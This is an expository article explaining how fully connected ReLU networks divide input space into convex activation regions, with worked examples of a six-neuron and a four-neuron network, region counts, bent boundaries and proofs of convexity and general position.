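# How fully connected ReLU networks divide input space into convex polytopes, layer by layer

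## Neurons, layers and the regions they define

A fully connected ReLU network is one of the simplest kinds of artificial neural network. It passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers and outputs one or more numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then replaces every negative sum with zero. This replacement, called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), divides the space of all possible inputs into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the whole network, however deep, reduces to a single linear formula plus a constant.

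The regions, together with the formula that holds on each, completely describe the function a fully connected ReLU network computes, which makes them useful to people who need guarantees. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that check how a trained network behaves when its inputs change by rewriting it as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) presents the inequalities that bound the region around an input as an exact explanation of a control policy's decision. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) lists other uses, including data compression and the study of toxicity in language models.

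Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, chose weights by hand to show that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that under fairly mild conditions networks with random weights have far fewer regions on average. Their upper bound on this average depends on the number of neurons and not on the depth. They also measured similarly modest numbers of regions during and after training.

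### A single neuron

A neuron receives a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ). It holds one weight for each of them, and one further number, its bias b. From these it computes its preactivation,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

which is the weighted sum plus the bias. ReLU then turns z into max(0, z): a positive number passes unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise.

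Take a neuron with two inputs and z = x₁ + x₂ − 1. At the point (2, 1) its preactivation is 2, and its output is 2 as well. At (0, 0) the preactivation is −1 and the output is 0. The change from off to on happens where z = 0, along the straight line x₁ + x₂ = 1. With three inputs the same equation would describe a plane, and with one input a single point. The general word is hyperplane: a flat set of one dimension less than the space that contains it. A hyperplane has two sides, called half-spaces, and the neuron is on throughout one and off throughout the other. (A neuron whose weights are all zero is the exception. Its preactivation never varies, so it makes no cut.)

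The weight vector is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points towards the side where the neuron is on. Changing the bias shifts the hyperplane without turning it. The output rises in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane on the "on" side and stays at zero on the other, so its graph over a plane of inputs looks like a sheet of paper with one crease. The output is continuous because both sides give zero at the crease, and the function that a whole network of such neurons computes is continuous too.

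Conventions differ for a point exactly on the hyperplane. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) counts the neuron as off there, the convention used above, while Gaines and Bi record a third state, zero. The choice matters only on the boundaries, which have no volume.

### Layers and activation patterns

A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs. In a fully connected network, every neuron in a layer receives every output of the layer before it. One can stack the weights of the first layer's neurons as the rows of a matrix W₁ and collect their biases in a vector b₁. The layer's preactivations are then W₁x + b₁. A function of this type, a linear map followed by a constant shift, is an affine map. Applying ReLU to each entry gives the layer's output,

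h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁).

The second layer applies the same operation to h that the first applied to x, with its own W₂ and b₂, and each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. These are called the hidden layers. The output layer follows them and usually computes weighted sums without applying ReLU.

For a given input, each hidden neuron is either on or off. The list of these states across the whole network is the input's activation pattern, usually written as a string of ones and zeros. A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable patterns, but many of them never occur. A visual walk-through from Jane Street, a trading firm, shows a single layer of eight neurons acting on a plane. Eight neurons have 256 conceivable patterns, but eight lines in a plane produce only 37, because no arrangement of the lines leaves a region for every combination of sides. Some patterns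 are also impossible because two neurons have exactly opposite preactivations, so no input can turn both on.

### Why a fixed pattern makes the network affine

ReLU is the only part of the network that is not affine, and fixing the pattern removes the difficulty. Once it is settled which first-layer neurons are on, ReLU does nothing more than keep the entries of the on neurons and erase the others. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix D₁ does the same, with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The output of the first layer becomes h = D₁(W₁x + b₁). Feeding this to the second layer gives its preactivations:

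W₂h + b₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂).

The bracket contains no x, so the whole expression is a matrix times the input plus a constant. A third layer puts W₃D₂ in front of the matrix, and each further layer does the same with its own weights and switches. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, carry the calculation through to the output. For a network with L hidden layers the matrix is

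W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

and the constant is the sum of every layer's bias, each carried forward through the matrices that come after it. In networks without biases, the kind that Finkel and colleagues study, the constant vanishes.

In this formula, the weight matrices are the same on every region, and only the zeros and ones in the D matrices differ. Each zero erases one row of a weight matrix. When an input crosses the boundary of one neuron, a single diagonal entry flips. If every neuron in some layer is off on a region, that layer's D is the zero matrix, so the product is zero and the output is constant there.

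### Why the regions are convex polytopes

The set of all inputs that share one activation pattern is an activation region. Its shape follows from the same algebra, but it is not obvious why the condition "this second-layer neuron is on" amounts to a linear inequality. The neuron's preactivation is not an affine function of the input overall, because it depends on which first-layer neurons are on.

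Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, settle this one layer at a time. First-layer preactivations are affine in the input everywhere, so the required states of the first layer can be written as linear inequalities. Among the inputs that satisfy them, D₁ is fixed and the second-layer preactivations are also affine, so their required signs give further linear inequalities. The affine formula for a second-layer neuron is wrong elsewhere in input space, but the first-layer inequalities already exclude those inputs. The same argument then applies to the third layer.

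They illustrate the steps with a small network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, one output and no biases. The first-layer preactivations are x₁, x₂ and −x₂. From the first layer's outputs h₁, h₂ and h₃, the second layer computes the preactivations −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃. The output layer adds the second layer's first and third outputs and subtracts its second. In the pattern 110 110, the first two neurons of each hidden layer are on and the third is off.

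- The first layer requires x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0. Its outputs are then x₁, x₂ and 0.
- The second layer's preactivations become x₂ − x₁, x₂ and 0, so the pattern requires x₂ > x₁ and x₂ > 0, while the last condition, 0 ≤ 0, always holds.
- The output is (x₂ − x₁) − x₂, which is −x₁.

The six neurons give six inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy them all form the wedge where x₂ > x₁ > 0. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that, in general, an activation region is the solution set of one linear inequality for each hidden neuron. Many of these inequalities may be redundant. In the wedge, x₁ > 0 and x₂ > x₁ imply the other four. Woods and colleagues find the redundant ones in larger networks with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. They set one inequality aside and check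 whether the remaining ones imply it. If so, it contributes no side to the region and can be removed.

Each inequality defines a half-space, so an activation region is an intersection of half-spaces. A half-space is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, because an affine function on a segment stays between its values at the two ends. Any intersection of half-spaces is therefore convex too, and a flat-sided convex set of this kind is called a convex polytope. Some authors, including Stargalla and colleagues, reserve "polytope" for bounded sets and use "polyhedron" for the general case. Here a polytope may extend to infinity, as the wedge does. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, state that the input space of the whole network divides into convex polytopes, on each of which the network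 computes a linear function.

### Activation regions and linear regions

A network can compute the same affine function on two neighbouring activation regions. A neuron may switch between them without affecting the output, for instance because its signal does not pass through the next layer there. The literature therefore also uses the term linear region for a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network's output is one affine function. Unlike an activation region, a linear region depends only on the function the network computes, not on the state of every hidden neuron. The six-neuron network shows the difference.

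| Inputs | Activation pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0 | 010 110 | 0 |
| x₁ < 0 and x₂ < 0 | 001 001 | −x₂ |
| x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0 | 101 001 | −x₂ |
| 0 < x₂ < x₁ | 110 010 | −x₂ |
| 0 < x₁ < x₂ | 110 110 | −x₁ |

Five of the 64 conceivable patterns occupy an area of the plane. Two more occur only on the horizontal axis, one on each side of the origin, but Hanin and Rolnick don't count such thin sets. The regions in the three middle rows border one another and share the output −x₂, so they merge, and the network has three linear regions. The merged region is not convex. It contains the points (−4, −1) and (4, 3) but not their midpoint (0, 1), where the network outputs 0 and −x₂ is −1.

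The terms "activation region" and "linear region" are often used interchangeably, and Stargalla and colleagues count six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in use. The definitions differ in whether they refer to activation patterns or only to the function, and in whether they require regions to be convex. In practice, the difference between activation regions and linear regions may be small. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the number of linear regions never exceeds the number of activation regions, and that for all but exceptional weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions. The six-neuron network uses a special choice of weights, with zeros and matching ones.

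### Cuts in input space, images in feature space

One of two ways to draw what the layers do is to stay in input space and add cuts. The first layer's hyperplanes divide the space into regions, which the second layer then subdivides. Gaines and Bi give an example with two inputs in which three first-layer neurons cut the plane into seven regions. The boundary of a single second-layer neuron passes through six of these and splits each in two, making thirteen. This boundary is straight within each of the seven regions because the neuron's preactivation is affine there.

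The other picture follows the inputs through the layers. Each hidden layer has a feature space, with one coordinate for each neuron's output, and the network maps every input to a point in that space. The image of a set of inputs is the set of points they map to. ReLU outputs are never negative, so images always lie in the part of feature space where no coordinate is below zero.

In the six-neuron network, the first layer maps the input plane into a three-dimensional feature space. The upper right quadrant maps without distortion to a quarter-plane on which h₃ = 0. The lower right quadrant becomes a second quarter-plane, at right angles to the first, on which h₂ = 0. In the left half of the plane, x₁ is negative, so the first neuron outputs zero. The upper left quadrant therefore collapses onto the h₂ axis and the lower left onto the h₃ axis. Huchette and colleagues point out that a region's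 image can have no more dimensions than the number of neurons that are on in the layer, and each of these two quadrants has only one neuron on. No later layer can separate inputs that land on the same point.

In feature space, each neuron in the next layer cuts along a flat hyperplane, just as first-layer neurons do in input space. Fu (2025), in *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks*, describes a later neuron's boundary in input space as the preimage of that hyperplane, the set of all inputs that map onto it. The earlier layers apply different affine maps in different regions, so the preimage generally changes direction from one region to the next, which is why it is called a "bent hyperplane". Montúfar and colleagues describe this effect as folding. For example, a few ReLU neurons can together take the absolute value of both coordinates of a plane, which folds all four quadrants onto one.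 A single straight cut through that quadrant then appears four times in the input plane, once in each quadrant.

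## A four-neuron network worked out by hand

A network with two inputs and four hidden neurons is small enough to solve completely, and it already shows bent boundaries, merged inputs and a linear region that is not convex. Call the inputs x and y. The neurons of the first layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(y),

those of the second layer compute

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) and g₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − 0.5),

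and the output is f = g₁ + 2g₂. Each symbol stands both for a neuron and for the number it outputs. At the input (2, 1), for instance, the first layer gives (2, 1), the second gives (2, 0.5), and f is 3.

In matrix form, W₁ is the identity matrix and b₁ is zero. The rows of W₂ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and b₂ is (−1, −0.5).

### What the first layer merges

Neuron h₁ is active where x > 0 and h₂ where y > 0, so the first layer cuts the plane along its two axes. It maps the four quadrants to very different sets in feature space.

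- In the upper right quadrant both neurons are on, and the point (x, y) goes to (x, y). The quadrant keeps its shape.
- In the upper left only h₂ is on. Every point goes to (0, y), so the quadrant collapses onto the h₂ axis.
- In the lower right only h₁ is on, and the quadrant collapses onto the h₁ axis.
- In the lower left both neurons are off, and the whole quadrant lands on the origin.

The image of the plane is therefore a quarter-plane, and three of the four quadrants map to its boundary. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) relates the location of an output point to the size of the set of inputs that map to it. A point in the interior of the quarter-plane comes from a single input. The point (0, 3) lies on an edge, which has one dimension fewer than the quarter-plane, and comes from the ray of inputs with y = 3 and x at most zero. The origin has two dimensions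 fewer and comes from a full quadrant.

Later layers cannot distinguish inputs that the first layer maps to the same point. The first layer maps both (−1, 3) and (−5, 3) to (0, 3). The second layer receives only this output, so it and every layer after it must give the same result for both inputs, whatever their weights are. Here f equals 2 at both.

Other weights in the first layer would move the merged sets but could not remove them. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that a ReLU layer with fewer than twice as many neurons as inputs always sends some distinct inputs to the same output, so a layer with two inputs needs at least four neurons to avoid this. Four well-chosen neurons are enough, as Xie (2026) notes in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*. A layer that outputs ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) loses no information, because subtracting the second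 output from the first gives x, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives y.

Layers with random weights need more neurons per input to keep different points distinct. Xie studies layers without biases whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, as the number of inputs grows. Below a certain ratio of neurons to inputs, such a layer almost surely maps some different points to the same output, and above it the layer almost surely keeps all points distinct. The proof places this ratio between 4 and 7, and numerical work puts it near 6.7. The result depends on how many neurons are on at each point. Where fewer neurons are on than there are inputs, the point can move in some direction without changing the layer's output, as happens in three of the small network's four quadrants.

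### Straight cuts in feature space, bent ones in input space

The second layer's cuts are two straight lines in the feature space of the first layer. Neuron g₁ switches along h₁ + h₂ = 1, which crosses the quarter-plane from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Neuron g₂ switches along h₁ − h₂ = 0.5, which starts at (0.5, 0) on the h₁ axis and runs up and to the right without end. The two lines cross at (0.75, 0.25).

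To find the same boundaries in input space, one can take each quadrant in turn and substitute the formulas for h₁ and h₂ that hold there. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) does the same for flat-sided sets in general, pulling them back through each affine piece of the layer separately.

In the upper right quadrant, h₁ = x and h₂ = y, so the boundaries are x + y = 1 and x − y = 0.5. In the upper left, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = y, so the boundary for g₁ is y = 1. The preactivation of g₂ would be zero at y = −0.5, but that line lies outside the quadrant, so g₂ stays off and makes no cut there. In the lower right, h₂ = 0 and the boundaries are x = 1 and x = 0.5. In the lower left, the preactivations of g₁ and g₂ equal their biases, −1 and −0.5, so neither neuron makes a cut.

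The boundary of g₁ follows y = 1 from the left to (0, 1), then x + y = 1 to (1, 0), then x = 1 straight down. The boundary of g₂ follows x − y = 0.5 from the upper right to (0.5, 0), then x = 0.5 straight down. The vertical and horizontal rays result from the merging. For example, the feature-space cut of g₁ meets the h₂ axis only at (0, 1), and a whole ray of inputs maps to that point.

The second layer's preactivations are W₂D₁W₁x plus a constant, so each piece of a neuron's boundary is perpendicular to that neuron's row of W₂D₁W₁, the piece's normal vector. Since W₁ is the identity, D₁ either keeps each entry of the neuron's row of W₂ or sets it to zero.

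| Quadrant | Diagonal of D₁ | Normal of g₁ | Normal of g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Upper left | 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Lower left | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Lower right | 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The weights of g₁ are 1 and 1 everywhere. Its boundary turns by 45 degrees at an axis only because one entry of D₁ flips there. Hanin and Rolnick prove in general that a later neuron's boundary bends only where it meets an earlier neuron's. *GINN* (Darlow, 2018) shows the same behaviour in a trained network that predicts from a pixel's coordinates whether it is black or white. The first layer's boundaries stay straight throughout training, and the later layers' boundaries bend where they meet them.

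A boundary that reaches an axis continues on the other side, at least for ordinary choices of weights, because the preactivation is continuous and so is zero at the meeting point from either side. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) use this in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* to list every shape that a second-layer boundary can take when two first-layer lines cross. Within each quadrant, the boundary is absent, a single segment or a single ray, except in degenerate cases where the preactivation is zero on the whole quadrant.

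### Ten activation regions

The first layer makes four activation regions, one in each quadrant. To find how the second layer subdivides them, we follow the Jane Street walk-through and try every on–off combination of the new neurons within each region, keeping those that some input satisfies. Two new neurons have four combinations, so the four quadrants give 16 candidates, of which ten occur. Each pattern in the table lists h₁, h₂, g₁ and g₂ in that order.

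| Quadrant | Further conditions | Pattern | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | x + y < 1 and x − y < 0.5 | 11 00 | 0 |
| Upper right | x + y > 1 and x − y < 0.5 | 11 10 | x + y − 1 |
| Upper right | x + y < 1 and x − y > 0.5 | 11 01 | 2x − 2y − 1 |
| Upper right | x + y > 1 and x − y > 0.5 | 11 11 | 3x − y − 2 |
| Upper left | y < 1 | 01 00 | 0 |
| Upper left | y > 1 | 01 10 | y − 1 |
| Lower left | none | 00 00 | 0 |
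| Lower right | x < 0.5 | 10 00 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0.5 < x < 1 | 10 01 | 2x − 1 |
| Lower right | x > 1 | 10 11 | 3x − 2 |

The quadrants contain four, two, one and three regions. The six missing candidates have contradictory conditions. In the lower right, for example, g₁ cannot be on while g₂ is off, because that would require x to be above 1 and below 0.5.

An activation pattern can have a formula even when no point in the plane produces that pattern. Substituting the impossible lower-right pattern into the matrix product gives x − 1, which the network never uses there. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar case in a small network for the XOR problem, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. That network has three linear regions, and a fourth formula corresponds to the remaining on/off combination of its two ReLU units.

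The number of first-layer neurons that are on in a region limits how many pieces the second layer can cut it into. With both on, the two cuts can cross and make four pieces. With one on, the second layer receives only one varying number, so its cuts are parallel and make at most three. With none on, the second layer's input is constant, so the region stays whole. The network can therefore have at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 regions. A theorem in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives the same limit for a network of this shape. The example has 10 regions because g₂ never turns on in the upper left quadrant. Changing the second layer to ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 1) and ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 1) puts two cuts in that quadrant and brings the total to 11.

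After the second layer, only the region with pattern 11 11 still has a two-dimensional image. Five regions map onto lines or parts of lines, and the four with both g₁ and g₂ off map to the origin. The loss of dimension is less obvious in the last row of the table, where both second-layer neurons are on. Both depend on x alone, so the region's image is a ray. Serra and colleagues prove that, in general, once a region's image has lost a dimension, no later layer can restore it.

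The second layer's outputs fill the region of its feature space where g₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ g₂ ≤ g₁ + 0.5. No input maps to a point outside this region, such as (0, 1). Some points in the region come from many inputs. For example, all inputs with y = 2 and x ≤ 0 map to (1, 0), as do all inputs on the segment of the line x + y = 2 from (0, 2) to (1.25, 0.75).

### Seven linear regions

Four rows of the table have output zero. Their regions, one in each quadrant, all meet at the origin, so they form a single linear region. The other six rows each have a different output formula, so the network has seven linear regions and ten activation regions.

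The merged region contains everything to the left of and below the two bent boundaries, and it has a dent at (0.5, 0). The points (0.7, 0.25) and (0.4, −0.25) both belong to it, but their midpoint, (0.55, 0), lies outside because g₂ is 0.05 and f is 0.1 there. The region is therefore not convex.

This merging is more robust than in the previous section's six-neuron network, where three regions shared the output −x₂ because the weights happened to match. Here the regions merge because the whole second layer is off, a cause that Hanin and Rolnick also identify. Near the origin, the preactivations of g₁ and g₂ are close to −1 and −0.5, so slightly changing all the weights and biases moves the boundaries a little but leaves both neurons off there. Pieces of all four first-layer regions therefore still share a constant output.

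It also hides parts of the first layer's lines from anyone who can observe only f. The graph of f has no crease along the y-axis below y = 1, or along the x-axis to the left of x = 0.5, even though h₁ and h₂ switch there.

Under the six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues collect, this network has 10, 10, 8, 7, 7 and 7 regions. The definition that gives eight requires convex regions but otherwise depends only on the function the network computes. The dented region is not convex, so it must be split in two, for instance along the x-axis to the left of (0.5, 0), while the other six stay the same.

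Gagneux and colleagues work through a very similar network by hand and find six linear regions. Their network has the same first layer and second-layer biases as this one, but its second layer computes ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − 1) and ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5), and its output is the unweighted sum of the two. Counting as above gives nine activation regions, because the two cuts do not cross in the upper right quadrant. Four regions with output zero again merge into one, but in their network the merged region is convex.

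The twin's whole output is a convex function, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The four-neuron example is not convex, since f is zero at both ends of the segment through the dent and positive in the middle. Each network has one negative weight in its second layer, but only the twin is convex because the networks differ in which other neurons are active where that weight takes effect.

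In the twin, the negative weight connects h₁ to the first neuron of the second layer. When x becomes positive, this weight lowers the output's slope by 1 wherever that neuron is on. But the other neuron is always on there too and raises the slope by 2, so the graph still bends upwards. In the example, the negative weight connects h₂ to g₂. Between (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), only g₂ is on, so when y becomes positive, the slope of f in the y direction drops from 0 to −2 with nothing to offset it. To determine the function's shape, one therefore has to know which neurons are on together as well as where each neuron's boundary lies.

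### One straight path through both layers

The input moves in a straight line from (−1, 3) to (3, −1), reaching (−1 + 4t, 3 − 4t) at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1. It starts in the upper left quadrant, crosses the upper right and ends in the lower right.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact method for finding the breakpoints of such a path one layer at a time. If a preactivation changes at a constant rate from p to q along a segment, it reaches zero at the fraction −p/(q − p) of the way. We discard fractions below 0 or above 1 because those points lie beyond the ends of the segment.

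For the first layer, x goes from −1 to 3 and reaches zero at t = 1/4. The coordinate y goes from 3 to −1 and reaches zero at t = 3/4. These breakpoints divide the path into three pieces, and on each of them the second layer's preactivations change at a constant rate. On the middle piece the preactivation of g₂ goes from −2.5 to 1.5, so it reaches zero at the fraction 2.5/4 = 0.625. The piece starts at t = 0.25 and lasts for 0.5, which puts the breakpoint at

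t = 0.25 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.5625.

The preactivation of g₁ is 1 throughout the middle piece. On the two outer pieces, every fraction falls outside the range. The path therefore has three breakpoints and passes through four of the ten activation regions.

| t | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 0.25 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 |
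| 0.5625 | (1.25, 0.75) | (1.25, 0.75) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.75 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1.5) | 4 |
| 1 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (2, 2.5) | 7 |

After the first layer, the path runs down the h₂ axis from (0, 3) to (0, 2), crosses to (2, 0) and continues along the h₁ axis to (3, 0). After the second layer, it moves from (2, 0) to (1, 0) and stays there while t goes from 0.25 to 0.5625. During this time, only g₁ is on in the second layer, and it depends only on x + y, which equals 2 along the entire path, so the output stays constant for almost a third of the input path. Then g₂ turns on, and the path rises to (1, 1.5) and ends at (2, 2.5).

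We get the path's length at each stage by adding the lengths of its straight pieces. It is 4√2 (about 5.66) in input space, 1 + 2√2 + 1 (about 4.83) after the first layer, and 1 + 0 + 1.5 + √2 (about 3.91) after the second.

The path gets shorter at each hidden layer, but the second layer stretches it before shortening it. The layer's weight matrix multiplies every distance by √2, so the path grows from 4.83 to about 6.83 before ReLU acts. ReLU then removes each preactivation's movement below zero. On the middle piece, the preactivation of g₂ travels a distance of 4, and 2.5 of that is below zero. The output layer lengthens the path again, as f falls from 2 to 1, stays constant, and then climbs to 7, for a total movement of 7.

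These lengths depend on the scale of the weights, unlike the breakpoints. Doubling the second layer's weights and biases would double the length after that layer to about 7.83. Every preactivation would keep its sign, so the boundaries, the ten regions and the three values of t would not change.

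## What is proved about the shape of the regions

In every fully connected ReLU network, activation regions are convex, and a neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Both facts follow because a neuron's preactivation is affine wherever no neuron in an earlier layer switches on or off. Other facts about shape hold for all weights outside a set of zero volume. Weights can be recovered from the bends in some networks but not in others.

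### Convexity, by induction on the layers

Hanin and Rolnick use the layer-by-layer argument about half-spaces to prove by induction that activation regions are convex. Suppose R is a convex activation region of the first k layers. Throughout R, the preactivation of a neuron in layer k + 1 equals w · x + c, where w · x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and the vector w and the number c depend on R. Intersecting R with one half-space for each neuron in layer k + 1 therefore gives a convex region of the first k + 1 layers. The induction starts from the whole input space, which is convex.

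The proof works for any activation function whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. One example is leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. If the graph has more than two pieces, a neuron's state can confine w · x + c to an interval. The half-space is then replaced by a slab between two parallel hyperplanes, which is also convex.

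Convexity also implies that a pattern never occurs in two separate places. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the activation regions are exactly the connected pieces of input space that remain after removing every point where some preactivation is zero. Each preactivation is continuous and never zero on a piece, so its sign is constant there, and the piece lies inside one activation region. An activation region is convex and therefore connected, so it cannot contain two pieces.

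### Where a boundary can bend, and by how much

The bending rule also follows from the formula w · x + c. Unless w = 0 and c = 0, a case discussed below, the new neuron's boundary either misses R or, inside R, lies on the flat hyperplane w · x + c = 0. The boundary can therefore change direction only at the walls of R, which are boundaries of neurons in earlier layers. It does not bend where it crosses the boundary of another neuron in the same layer. In the four-neuron network, for example, the boundaries of g₁ and g₂ cross at (0.75, 0.25) and both continue straight.

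Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, derives the size of the bend. Let u be the earlier neuron, with preactivation q(x), and suppose that u turns on at the crossing while all other earlier neurons keep their states. If the later neuron has preactivation p(x) before the crossing, then after it the preactivation is

p(x) + λq(x).

λ is the total weight with which u's output reaches the later neuron. If the two neurons are in adjacent layers, λ is a single entry of the weight matrix. If they are further apart, λ is the sum of the products of the weights along each path between them that passes only through active neurons.

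On u's boundary, q(x) is zero, so the two flat pieces meet there. If λ is zero, the later boundary continues straight. The larger λ is, the closer the second piece is to parallel with u's boundary. In the four-neuron network, h₁ turns on at the border between the upper left and upper right quadrants and feeds g₁ with weight 1, so g₁'s boundary changes from y − 1 = 0 to x + y − 1 = 0, a turn of 45 degrees. A weight of 3 would give 3x + y − 1 = 0, a turn of about 72 degrees.

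### Closed, separate and self-crossing boundaries

With two or more inputs, a bent hyperplane, unlike a flat one, can be bounded, come in several pieces or cross itself. A first layer that computes ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) is enough to produce examples of all three, because its first two outputs sum to |x| and its last two to |y|.

- A second-layer neuron with preactivation |x| + |y| − 1 has a closed boundary, a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The neuron is off inside it and on outside.
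- The preactivation |x| − |y| − 1 gives a boundary in two separate parts. One is a V that opens to the right from (1, 0), and the other is its mirror image.
- The preactivation |x| − |y| gives the two diagonals of the plane, so the boundary crosses itself at the origin.

The diamond and the two Vs keep their general shape if all the weights change slightly, but changing the bias from 0 to 0.01 or −0.01 splits the crossing into two separate curves.

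In general, small changes to the weights remove such crossings. Each point on a neuron's boundary lies in some smallest piece of the earlier subdivision, which may be a region, a wall, an edge or a corner. If the preactivation varies along some direction within that piece, it varies at the same rate along that direction in all the surrounding regions, because it is continuous and affine on each of them. Every short path in that direction near the point therefore crosses zero exactly once, so the boundary is a single sheet there. A boundary can cross itself only where the preactivation is constant along the piece. The simplest case is a corner, which contains no direction to move in. Networks without biases are an exception, because all their boundaries pass through the origin. In the plane, a second-layer boundary of such a network may consist of four or more rays that meet at the origin,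 and small changes to the weights do not separate them.

In a network with n ≥ 2 inputs, a neuron's boundary can close up only if some earlier layer has more than n neurons. *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements and the Topological Expressiveness of ReLU* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) proves that if such a network has one output and no hidden layer with more than n neurons, the set of inputs with a given output value is either empty or unbounded. Johnson and two other groups had proved this earlier by different arguments. The result applies to a neuron's boundary because the neuron's preactivation is itself the output of a smaller network.

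With n inputs, a first layer of n + 1 neurons is enough to produce a bounded region. For example, suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−x − y), and a second-layer neuron adds the three and subtracts 1. The second-layer neuron's boundary is a hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). For networks with a single hidden layer of n + 1 neurons, Grigsby and Lindsey prove that, for all but exceptional thresholds, the inputs with output above the threshold include at most one bounded piece, and the same holds for the inputs with output below it.

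### Boundaries that fill a region, and general position

If w = 0 and c = 0 on a region R, the neuron's preactivation is zero throughout R, so its "boundary" fills R. This can happen where an entire layer is off, because each preactivation in the next layer then equals its bias. If g₁ in the four-neuron network had bias 0 instead of −1, every point in the lower left quadrant would satisfy its boundary equation. To avoid this, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) defines a bent hyperplane using only regions where the preactivation varies.

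The filling has probability zero if the biases have a continuous probability distribution even when all the other parameters are known, a mild condition that Hanin and Rolnick assume. The filling requires the neuron's bias to cancel the rest of the constant term exactly. Only one value of the bias does this for each pattern of the earlier layers. There are finitely many patterns, and under the assumption the bias equals one of finitely many values with probability zero.

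Grigsby and Lindsey prove a broader result, that almost all ReLU networks are generic and transversal. A network is generic if the hyperplanes of every layer are in general position in the space of that layer's inputs. Hyperplanes in n-dimensional space are in general position if any p of them meet in a set of dimension n − p, or not at all when p exceeds n. In the plane, every two lines must cross and no three can share a point. A network is transversal, roughly, if each later boundary also cuts cleanly through the pieces that earlier layers leave, without passing through a corner. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all weights and biases. Grillo and Montúfar use a slightly different definition of "generic" and explain why the exceptions are rare. Each exception requires some polynomial in the weights and biases to equal zero, and the zeros of a polynomial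 have no volume unless it is zero everywhere.

The exceptions can matter even though they have zero volume. Networks whose biases all start at exactly zero violate the condition on the biases. If the first layer of such a network is no wider than the input, there is almost always a region where all first-layer neurons are off and every second-layer preactivation is exactly zero. Procedures that set many weights to zero can also produce networks that an "almost all" theorem does not cover.

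### A complex of cells and its labels

A list of regions does not record how they fit together. For that one also needs the walls between them, the edges where walls meet, and the corners. A polyhedral complex is a finite collection of convex polytopes, its cells, that includes every face of each cell. Any two cells that meet do so along a common face. Grigsby and Lindsey attach such a complex to every ReLU network and call it the canonical polyhedral complex. Its construction follows the layers:

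1. Start with the whole input space as the only cell.
2. On each cell, write the preactivations of the next layer as affine functions of the input.
3. Wherever one of these functions takes both signs on a cell, split the cell into the part where the function is at least zero, the part where it is at most zero, and the slice between them where it equals zero.
4. Repeat for each remaining layer.

The slices in neighbouring cells join up because preactivations are continuous. For a transversal network, the cells of full dimension are the activation regions together with their boundary points, and the lower-dimensional cells make up the bent hyperplanes. The complex of the four-neuron network has 10 regions, 14 edges and 5 corners.

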